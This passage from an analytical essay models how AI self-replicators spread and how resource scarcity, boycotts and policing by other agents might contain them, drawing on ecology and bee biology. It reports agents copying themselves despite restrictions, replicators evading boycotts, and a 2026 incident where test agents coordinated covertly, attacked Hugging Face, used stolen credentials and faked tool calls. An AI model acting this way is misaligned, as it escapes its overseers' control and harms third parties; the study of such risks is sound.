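| 3 days | 0.23 | 0.05 | doubles about every 14 days |
| 5 days | 0.14 | −0.04 | halves about every 17 days |
| 7 days | 0.10 | −0.08 | halves about every 9 days |

A lineage with a doubling time of days could therefore either grow quickly or die out. The Mirai figure may also be too high for an AI replicator, because it describes networks that internet providers had isolated, where somebody already knew about the infections. The Anthropic researchers also expect AI botnets to adapt to countermeasures, which Mirai could not do by itself.

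### Copying without instructions to copy

A replicator can appear in a population of non-replicators if one of them breaks the norm against self-copying. Tests of instructed copying give some evidence about refusal, because a model that refused would have scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 went along with the task in at least 81 percent of attempts. However, it was setting up another company's model, which a rule against copying itself might not forbid. An agent could follow that rule and still start a lineage of replicators, so a useful norm would also have to cover setting up other replicators.

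Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether agents built on 21 models would copy themselves without being told to. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines managed by software that can start and stop copies of a service on command. The researchers gave each model ten trials in each of two scenarios, and the agents' instructions did not mention copying.

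In the first scenario, requests overloaded the agent, and it had to bring its load back to a healthy level. In the second, an automatic process shut down copies of the agent's service to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. It could add copies to the existing group, where the process would keep removing them, or "escape" by setting up a separate group.

The main results cover ten of the models, three of them tested both with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode, which makes 130 trials per scenario. The agents copied themselves in 123 trials of the first scenario and 98 of the second. They escaped in 23 trials of the second. The models behaved very differently, as the results for five of them show:

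| Model | Overload: trials with copying | Overload: trials with excess copying | Shutdown: trials with copying | Shutdown: trials with excess copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10 of 10 | 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 10 of 10 | 1 | 9 of 10 | 6 |
| o4-mini | 9 of 10 | 6 | 10 of 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 9 |

Copying counts as excess when an agent makes more copies than the task requires. In the overload scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies in ten trials, none of them excess, while Qwen 2.5 made 66 and exceeded the requirement every time. A second measure, the "aggregate overuse count", is misnamed because it counts all copies, not only the excess ones.

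Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, but the high rates show only that these models readily copy themselves when it is useful and nobody has forbidden it. Adding copies is a standard way to handle an overload on such a cluster, and the instructions told the agents to take "appropriate measures", so an agent that made two copies and stopped was doing its job. The tests don't measure how often a model breaks a rule against copying.

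A follow-up test with four of the models comes closer to that question. Zhang and colleagues repeated the overload scenario but told the agents that they were not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources. This rules out new copies without mentioning them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself entirely and o4-mini did so in only 2 of 10 trials, but Qwen3-32B still copied itself in 9 and Claude Sonnet 4 in all 10. In total, agents copied themselves in 21 of 40 trials despite the restriction. (The researchers write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their own figures show this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.)

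Zhang and colleagues then added a threat that an agent would be shut down and replaced if it failed. With the threat, o4-mini copied itself in 3 trials instead of 2, and its trials with excess copying rose from 0 to 2. They read this as a sign that the threat of shutdown can override a restriction. With ten trials, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the other three models copied themselves as often as before.

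Their composite risk score also needs caution. It multiplies the share of trials with copying by the average of two numbers: the share with excess copying, and the total number of copies rescaled to between 0 and 1. In the shutdown scenario, Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode copied itself in every trial and to excess in 40 percent of them, so its score could be at most 0.7, but the published score is 0.85. The score falls to 0.70 with reasoning, which the researchers present as evidence that reasoning makes copying less reckless. But excess copying was more common with reasoning, occurring in 7 trials compared with 4 without it.

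The copies in these tests ran on the operator's own cluster, where the operator could delete them. The experiment did not track whether the copies made further copies, so its results cover only the original model's behaviour. The models in the main results date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

Small tests cannot detect the rare failures that matter most for a large population. If an agent never copies itself in ten trials, its true rate of self-copying could still be as high as 26 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails no more than once in a million days, researchers would need about three million agent-days of realistic testing without a failure.

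| Quantity | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copying rate (b) | Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, or growth of roughly 0.10 to 0.35 per day. In the test by Palisade Research, a model on one processor succeeded in 33 percent of attempts. | Copies per day on real devices with ordinary security |
| Removal rate (m) | About 0.18 per day for Mirai, calculated from the clean-up figure in *Anthropic предупреждает* | A field measurement for AI replicators, including those that nobody has yet noticed |
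| How often an agent breaks the norm | Agents that Zhang and colleagues had told not to use cluster resources copied themselves in 21 of 40 trials. | A rate per agent per day in ordinary use, for agents trained to refuse |

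## Withholding resources from replicators

A replicator needs a machine for each new copy, so anything that makes machines harder to get lowers its copying rate, b. The basic model treated b as fixed, however many non-replicators there were. But non-replicators take up machines, and agents that sell hosting or pay for work can refuse to deal with replicators. Either effect could in principle push b below the removal rate, m, without anyone finding or deleting a copy.

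### Tilman's resource rule

The American ecologist David Tilman worked out what happens when several species compete for one scarce resource. In a lake short of phosphorus, for example, each species of algae has a break-even level, the concentration of phosphorus at which it just replaces itself. A species that has the lake to itself multiplies until it has drawn the phosphorus down to its own break-even level. A newcomer can then grow only if its break-even level is lower. If it is, the newcomer draws the phosphorus down further, and the resident species starves.

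Ecologists' tests have mostly supported the rule. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a review in which about 75 percent of tests supported it, and another in which 23 of 25 studies of drifting algae strongly supported it. Most tests involved such algae or grassland plants, according to *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, so applying the rule to software means relying on its logic rather than on these results.

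For replicators, let F be the percentage of computing capacity that is free for them to take. A standard curve for growth on a limited resource then gives the copying rate:

b = b_max × F / (k + F)

Here b_max is the copying rate when machines are plentiful, and k is the free capacity at which a replicator copies itself at half that rate. A replicator with a low k is efficient, because it can still find and use machines when few are free. Setting b equal to m gives the break-even level:

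F* = m × k / (b_max − m)

Bernhardt, Kratina and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources*, used the same formula to estimate the break-even levels of algae.

Suppose b_max is 0.5 per day, m is 0.1 and k is 20 percent, so the replicator needs 5 percent of capacity to be free. If non-replicators leave only 2 percent free, b is about 0.045 and the lineage shrinks. The table shows what happens if the replicator becomes more efficient while the residents still leave 2 percent:

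| k | Break-even level | b at 2% free | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.045 | halves every 13 days |
| 12% | 3% | 0.071 | halves every 24 days |
| 8% | 2% | 0.100 | stays level |
| 6% | 1.5% | 0.125 | doubles every 28 days |
| 4% | 1% | 0.167 | doubles every 10 days |

The replicator can invade once its break-even level drops below 2 percent, but a higher removal rate, m, raises that level. With k at 6 percent, doubling m from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the break-even level from 1.5 to 4 percent, and the lineage shrinks again. Occupying machines and deleting copies therefore reinforce each other.

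### Residents that do not reproduce

If half the algae in a lake die, the survivors multiply on the phosphorus this frees until they have drawn it down again. Non-replicators can't recover like this, because they hold capacity only while someone supplies and pays for them. If operators cut their spending by a tenth, non-replicators that held 98 percent of capacity will hold about 88 percent, leaving about 12 percent free. Even the inefficient replicator that needs 5 percent can then invade, and its lineage doubles about every eight days.

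Keeping machines occupied is also expensive. With ten million machines in the world, reducing free capacity from 5 to 2 percent means running another 300,000 around the clock, even without useful work for them. Operators normally keep some machines idle to handle surges in demand, and every new data centre adds capacity that someone must fill.

A successful invader's share of capacity depends on what operators do when an agent stops. Suppose that non-replicators hold 98 percent of capacity, the other 2 percent is free, and a replicator with a break-even level of 1.5 percent invades. If operators keep their machines reserved between agents, the non-replicators still hold 98 percent and the replicators level off at 0.5 percent. Suppose instead that operators release each machine and look for another in the common pool, so that the number of agents they start each day is proportional to free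 capacity. When free capacity falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, daily starts fall by a quarter. The non-replicators then also decline by a quarter, to 73.5 percent of capacity, and the replicators end up with 25 percent.

Selection can also lower a replicator's break-even level. Bernhardt and colleagues grew five populations of a green alga for about 285 generations under each of several kinds of scarcity. When phosphorus was scarce, the break-even level for it fell in all five populations, by between 43 and 85 percent. A replicator that needed 5 percent of capacity would have to cut that need by 60 percent to invade a population that left 2 percent free, a reduction within that range. But when nitrogen was scarce, the break-even level for it fell in only two populations, stayed the same in two and rose in one. In dim light, no population came to need less light, and two came to need more.

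The algae had time to adapt because their populations survived throughout the experiment. A lineage that needs 5 percent of capacity and finds only 2 percent free is shrinking, so it would have to adapt quickly, or improve somewhere with more free capacity and then spread. Selection cannot improve non-replicators because they have no offspring. Engineers can make them use fewer resources, but whether they keep occupying a machine still depends on whether someone thinks they are worth running.

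### Refusing to deal with replicators

Agents can also refuse to trade with a replicator, or to host, pay or work for it. Refusal could greatly hinder a replicator that rents its machines, since it needs a host and income.

Suppose a replicator would make 0.3 copies a day if every host accepted it, and that a share p of hosts decline. If it can ask only one host for each copy it tries to make, b is 0.3 × (1 − p). With m at 0.1, the lineage stops growing once two thirds of hosts decline. But software can send many requests at little cost. If the replicator can ask n hosts and needs only one to accept, then:

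b = 0.3 × (1 − p^n)

| Hosts asked per copy | Share that must decline to stop growth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 100 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.96% |

Even these figures hold only if each copy has to search for a host itself. A replicator that finds a willing host can give its copies the address, so they don't need to search. The size of the lineage then depends on how many machines the willing hosts have, and the share of hosts that decline hardly matters. One company with 10,000 machines could support thousands of copies. Refusals also make it more profitable to break the boycott, because replicators with few places to go will pay more.

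A boycott works better where replicators depend on a few suppliers. *Personality self-replicators*, which concerns agents that call a hosted model, identifies three kinds of supplier that could cut them off: hosting companies can shut down servers, model providers can block calls, and financial services can withhold funds. An agent that needs all three fails if every supplier of any one kind turns it away.

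The essay also explains how agents could get around each refusal. An agent can switch to another model or provider, including an openly published model, and can disguise its requests. When the essay appeared, only the most sophisticated models could sustain long-running agents, but its author expected more models to become able to. Agents paid in cryptocurrency may be able to move to new tokens faster than anyone can shut the old ones down. Agents could also move to a hosting network that no company controls. One project, Moltbunker, claimed to offer this. The author suspected it was a scam but thought a working version could plausibly appear within a year.

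People might also help an agent copy itself, and the essay lists persuasion, payment and misguided ideology as possible reasons. Replicators would therefore still have potential hosts and customers even if every AI agent joined a boycott. A boycott also depends on hosts recognizing replicators, since a host that cannot tell them from ordinary customers will serve them however firmly it opposes self-copying.

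### Programs that must earn their energy

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) studied self-copying programs that use up a limited resource with every action. They started with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of code for the Z80, an old and simple processor. In each round, every program received 24 units of energy and was paired with another. The two shared one stretch of memory, and each instruction used one unit of energy. The program with more energy was more likely to act next. There was no copy command, so a program could reproduce only by writing its own code over its partner's.

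Programs could also steal energy, but a fifth of what they stole was lost. Self-copying programs emerged from the random code, and stealing stayed rare even when partners met at random and could not remember earlier encounters. Jha and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that stealing can use up a pair's energy before a copy is complete. Two programs receive 48 units of energy between them, and an efficient copier needs about 11 steps. If it steals δ units at each step, each step uses up 1 + 0.2 × δ units of their shared energy, so the energy runs out too early if δ is more than about 17. In a test without mutations, stealing did fall sharply when the amount per theft rose from 16 to 32.

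Starvation cannot be the whole explanation. In a wider set of runs that also varied how much energy each theft wasted, thieves made up 31 percent of programs when each theft took 16 units, 8 percent at 24 units, and 30 percent at 64. A simplified model suggests that timing also matters. Thieves took over despite the waste when energy levels after an encounter decided which program copied itself, but programs that did not steal won when energy levels before the encounter decided it.

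In most runs, programs received energy without having to work for it. In another set, they received free energy only when their reserves fell below a threshold, such as a quarter of the maximum, and had to solve simple sums or steal to build up more. A program could work alone by adding a constant to its own number, or do a joint task by adding its partner's number to its own. On a scale where each program earned 5 if both worked alone, each earned 6 if both did the joint task. If only one did the joint task, it earned 2 and its partner earned 7. The programs nevertheless came to favour the joint task, while stealing rose briefly and then declined. They solved fewer sums when free energy was more plentiful.

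The experiment supports the idea of a break-even level. In preliminary runs, Jha and colleagues found that programs starved before they could copy themselves if the energy supply was too low. The experiment offers no support for a norm against copying, because the programs they call cooperative only refrain from stealing and still reproduce by overwriting others. Scarcity did not favour restraint in copying either. When programs had to earn their surplus, selection produced programs that were better at earning it. A boycott that cut off gifts and free accounts but left some paid work open might also favour replicators that were good at that work, although AI agents differ greatly from these 32-byte programs.

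### Machines that nobody sells

Neither occupation nor a boycott protects a machine that a replicator can break into. A replicator that steals computing power doesn't need a seller, and a busy server can be as easy to hijack as an idle one. Insecure household devices, such as TV boxes, are a particular problem because no agent occupies them and nobody has to rent them out. Non-replicators could occupy other people's devices only by breaking into them first.

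Bacteria offer a close parallel. In *Strain displacement in microbiomes via ecological competition*, Bakkeren, Piskovsky and colleagues (2025) modelled a rare strain arriving in an established community and found that it grows faster than it is lost only if it has a "private" nutrient that the residents cannot use. To test this, they disabled the genes that let a resident strain of *E. coli* feed on sorbitol, a sugar alcohol, and added sorbitol to the culture. An invader that could use sorbitol became established among these residents, but it failed against residents that could also use sorbitol, even when it carried a toxin that killed them.

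Once the invader had its private nutrient, the two strains coexisted without the toxin, but with it the invader displaced the resident. A lineage could similarly multiply on household devices and then attack machines that non-replicators occupy. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that replicators might break into data centres to speed up their growth, though Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate this.

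Insecure devices are plentiful. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* notes that Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices reported in 2025, included more than 1.8 million Android devices. At fifteen devices per copy, as in Anthropic's test with TV boxes, they could run 120,000 copies, though very slowly.

Securing devices can lower b where a boycott cannot, but the first improvements may have little effect on growth. Suppose that replicators can probe thousands of devices a day but need a day or more to set up each copy. A shortage would then slow them only when insecure devices became rare, so k might be as low as 1 percent. With b_max at 0.5 and m at 0.1, halving the insecure share of devices from 40 to 20 percent lowers b only from 0.49 to 0.48. The lineage stops growing only when the share falls to 0.25 percent. However, halving the share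 roughly halves the largest size the lineage can reach.

Gaps in security also do less damage than gaps in a boycott. A host that breaks a boycott can serve thousands of copies and buy more machines with what they pay, whereas an unsecured TV box can run one copy at most. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic called for stronger security to make it harder for replicators to spread. Anthropic's researchers did not expect this to be enough. According to Cybernews, they also wanted people to prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay".

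## Detecting and removing copies

Non-replicators can also raise a replicator's removal rate, m, by finding its copies and shutting them down or reporting them to someone who can. The norm then becomes "do not copy yourself, and remove any agent that does". Unlike refusal alone, this norm can resist invasion, because a replicator's success now depends on the agents around it.

### How many police it takes

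Let r be the lineage's growth rate before any policing. Suppose that N non-replicators act as police, and that each has a small chance c per day of finding and removing any particular replicator. Every replicator then faces an extra removal rate of cN:

change in R per day = (r − cN) × R

The lineage shrinks if cN is greater than r, where N is the number of police agents, c is the rate at which each one finds a given replicator, and r is the lineage's growth rate without policing. If the lineage would otherwise double every five days, r is about 0.139 per day, so a million police agents could stop it with c just above 0.000000139 per day. At that rate, each agent would find a given replicator about once in 20,000 years.

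The policing norm can also pass the ESS test. A replicator's expected payoff falls to 1 − m + b − cN, while a non-replicator's stays at 1 − d if it loses nothing by policing. The norm is therefore stable if cN is greater than r + d. With d at 0.1, stability requires an extra removal rate above 0.239 per day, while a rate above 0.139 is enough to make the lineage shrink.

Weaker policing still makes a lone founder's lineage more likely to die out. With b at 0.3 and m at 0.2, adding 0.05 to the removal rate cuts the lineage's chance of lasting from one in three to one in six, even though the average lineage still grows.

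This model assumes that the police can remove the same fraction of a lineage each day, however large it grows. If cN is 0.2, they remove 20 copies a day from a lineage of 100, but they would have to remove 200,000 a day from a lineage of a million.

### When a lineage outruns the police

A more realistic model gives the police a ceiling. Let C be the most copies they can remove in a day, and h the number of replicators at which they remove half that many. Ecologists use the same curve for predators, which eat more as prey become common, but only up to a point:

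change in R per day = r × R − C × R / (h + R)

While the lineage is tiny, policing removes each replicator at an extra rate of about C/h, so the lineage cannot invade if C/h is greater than its growth rate r. As the lineage grows, the same police effort is spread over more copies, and the extra rate falls. Growth and removal balance when the lineage's size R equals C/r − h. A smaller lineage shrinks, but a larger one keeps growing even with the police working at full capacity.

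Suppose that the police can remove 1,000 copies a day, the lineage doubles every five days, and h is small enough to ignore. The limit is then about 7,200 copies, which a lineage with one founder reaches some 64 days after an undetected start. The outcome depends heavily on when policing begins:

| Policing begins | Copies by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Day 50 | 1,024 | eliminated in about a day |
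| Day 60 | 4,096 | eliminated in about 6 days |
| Day 63 | 6,208 | eliminated in about 14 days |
| Day 65 | 8,192 | escapes, with about 132,000 copies by day 100 |

Extra capacity gives the police little more time. If they could remove 10,000 copies a day instead of 1,000, they could contain up to about 72,000 copies, but the lineage would reach that limit only 17 days later. Slowing the lineage helps more. If it doubled every ten days, 1,000 removals a day would be enough for up to 14,400 copies, which it would not reach until about day 138. Measures that make machines harder to get therefore also give the police more time.

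Police agents that do not copy themselves increase in number only when people start more of them, whereas predators have more young when prey is plentiful and immune cells multiply when they recognise an infection. If developers doubled police capacity every ten days once policing began, the limit on the lineage's size at that moment would rise from 7,200 to 14,400 copies. If they doubled it every five days, the police would eventually catch up with a lineage of any size, as long as both sides could keep finding machines.

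### Honeybees that eat one another's eggs

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher found in experiments that workers strongly discriminated against male eggs laid by other workers. Workers eat these eggs, and only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used inherited markers to identify which eggs came from workers. He estimated that only about one worker in 10,000 laid eggs, but that these laid about 7 percent of the colony's male eggs. If 7 percent of the eggs produce only 0.1 percent of the males, a worker's egg is about 75 times less likely than a queen's to become an adult, so rare laying alone doesn't explain the low share of workers' sons. Visscher described the result as a stalemate, in which some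 workers keep laying eggs and others keep removing them.

Policing may also reduce the number of workers that try to lay eggs. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee, and found that a smaller share of workers laid eggs in species where nestmates killed workers' eggs more effectively.

Ten species are a small sample, but honeybee colonies that lose their queen show the same pattern. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* that policing stops in these colonies and about 40 percent of workers lay eggs, compared with 0.01 to 0.1 percent in colonies with a queen. Their theory predicts that 54 percent would lay if family ties were the only restraint. However, losing the queen changes more than policing, because the colony is dying and can now reproduce only by rearing a last batch of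 males.

Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) explained in a theoretical paper why few workers would try to reproduce under effective policing. A worker that lays eggs does less work for the colony, and if other workers eat the eggs, her genes gain nothing. Selection therefore favours workers that help to raise the queen's young. This deterrent would probably not work on an AI lineage, because no queen would copy a replicator that stopped copying itself. Policing would remove copies without selecting for restraint, and might favour copies that police overlook, much as some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing in other colonies.

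Worker bees can prevent excess queens from developing only if they control how larvae are fed. Honeybee workers decide how much food each larva gets, and only about 0.01 percent of female larvae become queens. In *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, queens and workers grow up in identical sealed cells, where the workers can't control their feeding. Up to 20 percent of the females become queens, although a colony needs only one or two a year, and the workers kill the surplus after they emerge.

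If part of a lineage ran on household devices that no police agent could inspect, that part would also keep growing at rate r, however thoroughly the police searched company servers.

### False alarms

Honeybee workers that police egg-laying also make mistakes. In experiments, they removed about 98 percent of the eggs laid by other workers. But over two days they removed 4.1 percent of the queen's eggs from worker cells and 9.6 percent from the larger cells where males develop. The queen replaced most of these within three days, so the errors did the colony little harm.

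AI police with similar error rates could fail to contain replicators. Suppose a detector correctly flags 98 percent of replicators each day and wrongly flags 4 percent of a million non-replicators. If there are 1,000 replicators, it raises 980 correct alarms and 40,000 false ones. Investigators who check 1,000 of these alarms a day, chosen at random, will find about 24 replicators. A lineage of 1,000 that doubles every five days adds about 139 copies a day, so it would grow faster than investigators could find its members.

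The number of replicators that investigators remove follows the same curve as before, with h equal to the number of false alarms divided by the detection rate, or about 40,800. C/h is then about 0.025 per day, well below r, so investigators are too slow even when there is only one replicator. They could stop a small lineage only if the detector wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.7 percent of non-replicators. Keeping a list of agents already cleared would also help, but a cleared agent could later start copying itself.

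Deleting every suspected agent without investigating would avoid the backlog. Developers can restart a wrongly deleted agent from its stored weights, but they may lose its unfinished work. Shutting down 40,000 innocent agents a day would also give customers a strong reason to want the policing turned off.

### How bodies control dividing cells

The human body faces a similar problem, because many of its roughly 10^14 cells keep dividing. *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution* explains that selection inside the body favours cells that are better at multiplying and surviving, even when this harms the body. Complex animals could evolve only once their ancestors had ways to suppress this competition.

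The body protects itself from harmful mutations partly by limiting how long most dividing lines of cells last. In the lining of the gut, long-lived stem cells produce cells that divide a few times, specialise and are shed within days. A harmful mutation in one of these short-lived cells usually leaves the body when the cells are shed. The equivalent for AI agents would be a fixed expiry date, which operators could enforce on their own machines but not on a copy that had escaped.

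Healthy cells can also recognise and eliminate weaker neighbours, a process *Cancer as a disease of old age* describes as cell competition. In both flies and mammals, cells with overactive growth signals can form tumours when they have no normal neighbours to compete with, but can be eliminated when normal cells surround them. As in the first policing model, the fate of a rare fast-growing type depends on the majority around it.

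The biologists Paul Nelson and Joanna Masel argued in 2017 that competition between cells cannot keep a body healthy indefinitely. Some cells become sluggish with age, while others stop cooperating and multiply at the body's expense. Competition removes the sluggish cells but favours the uncooperative ones, and without competition the sluggish cells build up. Their mathematical model therefore predicts that every multicellular organism will age in one or both of these ways.

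Later theoretical work looked for the best compromise. In *Optimal intercellular competition in senescence and cancer*, Mahadevan (2022) proposed that an intermediate level of competition between cells keeps an organism healthy for longest, though it only delays ageing. *Extending the Lifespan of Multicellular Organisms via Periodic and Stochastic Intercellular Competition* found that alternating between competition and cooperation could postpone cancer and lengthen life.

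The argument that decline is inevitable does not carry over directly to AIs that police other AIs. In the body, policing cells also divide and accumulate damage, so any of them can start causing the harm they are meant to prevent. By contrast, developers can replace a faulty AI that doesn't copy itself with a fresh copy from a stored file, without allowing it to compete or reproduce.

The dilemma would return if developers let police agents copy themselves to keep up with a fast-growing lineage. If each police agent had a one-in-a-million chance of ignoring a command to stop copying, a force of a million would have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one new replicator. The immune system carries a similar risk, since its own cells can become cancerous, as in lymphoma. Police agents that only developers can copy may multiply too slowly to keep up, but they do not add to the threat.

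### Who bears the cost of policing

Policing takes time and computing power, but it also benefits those who do none. Researchers on human cooperation call this the second-order problem: even if punishment stops people from cheating, it is unclear why anyone would take on the burden of punishing. Henrich and Boyd (2001) cite a 1992 result by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson that punishing can spread at first if the individual punisher gains more than they lose by it, but it cannot become more than modestly common. People who cooperate without punishing get the same protection without the burden.

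Suppose punishers leave 1 percent fewer descendants than people who cooperate but never punish. The ratio of punishers to other cooperators then halves about every 69 generations. Eventually too few punishers remain to deter cheating, and cheats can spread. The disadvantage is smaller when there are few cheats to punish, but it disappears only if staying ready to punish doesn't reduce the number of descendants punishers leave.

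*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) pointed out that people punish cheats even in one-off encounters, although in existing models cooperation between unrelated people was stable only in small groups. One proposed solution is collective punishment. In a 2010 model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, described in Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*, collective punishment can make cooperation a viable strategy if enough members of the group take part.

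Honeybees avoid much of the problem because the workers that police egg-laying benefit genetically from doing so. A queen mates with ten or more males, so most workers in a colony are half-sisters. If the queen has mated ten times, a worker is related to the queen's sons by 0.25, but to another worker's sons by only about 0.15 on average. More of a police worker's own genes are therefore passed on when a queen's egg replaces a worker's egg.

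Non-replicators have no such stake, but those that police also can't be outcompeted by those that don't, in the way Boyd and Richerson described. This follows from the population model, not from an experiment. An agent that does no policing and refuses to copy itself may save computing power, but the saving doesn't produce more agents like it. If a thousand such agents live among a million that police, they will remain a thousand unless someone starts more.

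The second-order problem instead moves to the developers who decide which agents to run. Suppose that ten companies of equal size each spend 1 unit on policing, and that each company's policing produces 3 units of benefit, shared equally among the ten. If all of them police, each gains 2 units overall, and if none do, each gains nothing. But a company that stops while the others continue gains 2.7 units, because it saves 1 unit and loses only 0.3 units of benefit.

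Developers could also remove policing much faster than natural selection would. They might retrain a model to save money or reduce false alarms, and the change could reach a million agents in a day. A successor trained from scratch might never learn to police.

A loss of policing might also go unnoticed. Suppose that full participation adds 0.35 per day to the removal rate of a lineage that would otherwise double every five days. Such lineages die out as long as at least about 40 percent of agents police. Developers could remove policing from half of their agents and still see every new lineage die out, but removing it from slightly more than another 10 percent would let new lineages grow. Regular tests with harmless simulated replicators could reveal the decline in policing before a real replicator appeared.

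Persuading every member of a large population to police is hard, but a few companies may run most of its agents. A contract or law requiring those companies to maintain policing would be much like the mutually agreed coercion that Hardin proposed, and it would apply to millions of agents at once.

### Would AI agents police one another?

Suppose that each non-replicator helps police the population by checking e other agents a day at random. It recognises a replicator with probability s and then reports it with probability p. If every report leads to removal and replicators are rare, this policing adds e × s × p to each replicator's daily removal rate.

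The result does not depend on the number of non-replicators, because a larger population provides more police but also more agents to check. A larger majority helps only if police can direct their searches towards likely replicators. With s at one half, one random check per agent per day would stop a lineage that doubles every five days if at least 28 percent of agents reported what they found. If only 5 percent did, each agent would have to make almost six checks a day.

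An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence about whether agents oppose wrongdoing by other agents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents used the store as a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

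In the attack, which did not involve self-copying, many agents learned that others were breaking the rules and had to decide how to respond. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90 percent joined the attack. The investigators describe one agent that declined to take part at all. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

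Declining to join the attack was equivalent to refusing to copy oneself. It removed one participant, while about 700 others carried on. Policing would have meant obstructing the others or alerting someone who could.

The agents enforced some rules among themselves. They developed messages such as HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering with shared work. Many agents complied, but some ignored the messages. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. After cases of impersonation, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys, and agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. The agents could therefore organise checks on one another, but they used these checks to coordinate their rule-breaking.

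The 90 percent figure does not show how often ordinary agents would side with a replicator. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of those on the board had received impossible tasks and gone looking for ways to cheat. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* also reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the test.

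The investigation also exposed weaknesses in using AI to detect misconduct. Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, because most were extremely long. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and had given the change an innocent-sounding description. The reviewing agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and a second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning it was. The investigators found no specific evidence that either reviewer had misled them on purpose.

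GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. If police and replicators run on the same model, they may share blind spots, and a replicator's reasons for copying itself may seem sensible to the agent meant to report it. Running police on a different model from the replicators would reduce this risk, although models trained on similar data could still make similar mistakes.

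Police may not be able to trust an agent's records either. At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while a different one ran. The investigators found only small tests of this, but acknowledged that they might have missed better fakes. Questioning agents may not help much. Axios reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute tested cheated at least some of the time on its cybersecurity evaluations, and that models often didn't admit it when asked. Police would do better to rely on evidence that a replicator cannot easily alter, such as a hosting company's logs of network traffic and rented machines.

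Even successful removal may achieve little if the conditions that allowed the problem remain. Agents were using an earlier message board in late June. OpenAI began a security investigation on July 5 after heavy traffic caused an outage, and the next day it replaced the package store, which erased the messages. It approved new experiments on July 7. By the evening of July 8, new agents had found ways to communicate through the new store, and 53 agents were posting on the new main board within three hours of its first message.

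## How reliable and how lasting prevention must be

Prevention fails when an agent that has always refused to copy itself starts doing so and its lineage becomes established. Let λ be the chance that a given agent starts copying itself on a given day, and w the chance that a lone founder's lineage becomes established. In the birth–death process, w is 1 − m/b if b is greater than m, and zero otherwise. If N agents run for T days and fail independently, the chance that none of them founds a lasting lineage is (1 − λ × w)^(N × T), which is very nearly:

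e^(−N × λ × w × T)

If each of a million agents has a one-in-a-billion chance per day (λ) of starting to copy itself, this will happen once every 1,000 days on average, or three or four times in ten years. With b at 0.3 and m at 0.2, w is one third, and the population has about a 30 percent chance of going ten years without a lasting lineage. Raising that chance to 99 percent would require a λ of about 8 in a trillion, or about one failure per agent every 330 million years.

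Ten times as many agents, or a period ten times as long, requires a failure rate ten times lower to keep the overall risk the same. At a rate of one in ten billion per agent per day, a million agents have an 89 percent chance of getting through ten years without a failure, but only a 30 percent chance of getting through a century.

Developers could not confirm a rate of 8 in a trillion by testing, because 95 percent confidence would require running a million agents under realistic conditions for about a thousand years without a failure. They would need some other reason for confidence, such as an understanding of how the model's weights produce its refusal.

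Lowering w helps exactly as much as lowering λ by the same proportion. If policing raises m from 0.2 to 0.25, w halves and the chance of getting through ten years rises from 30 to 54 percent. Training agents to fail half as often would have the same effect. If policing raises m above b, w is zero and no lineage lasts, however often agents fail.

### Leaks that removal can absorb

Call each appearance of a new founder a release. If there are v releases per day and m is greater than b, the average number of replicators at any time is:

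v / (m − b)

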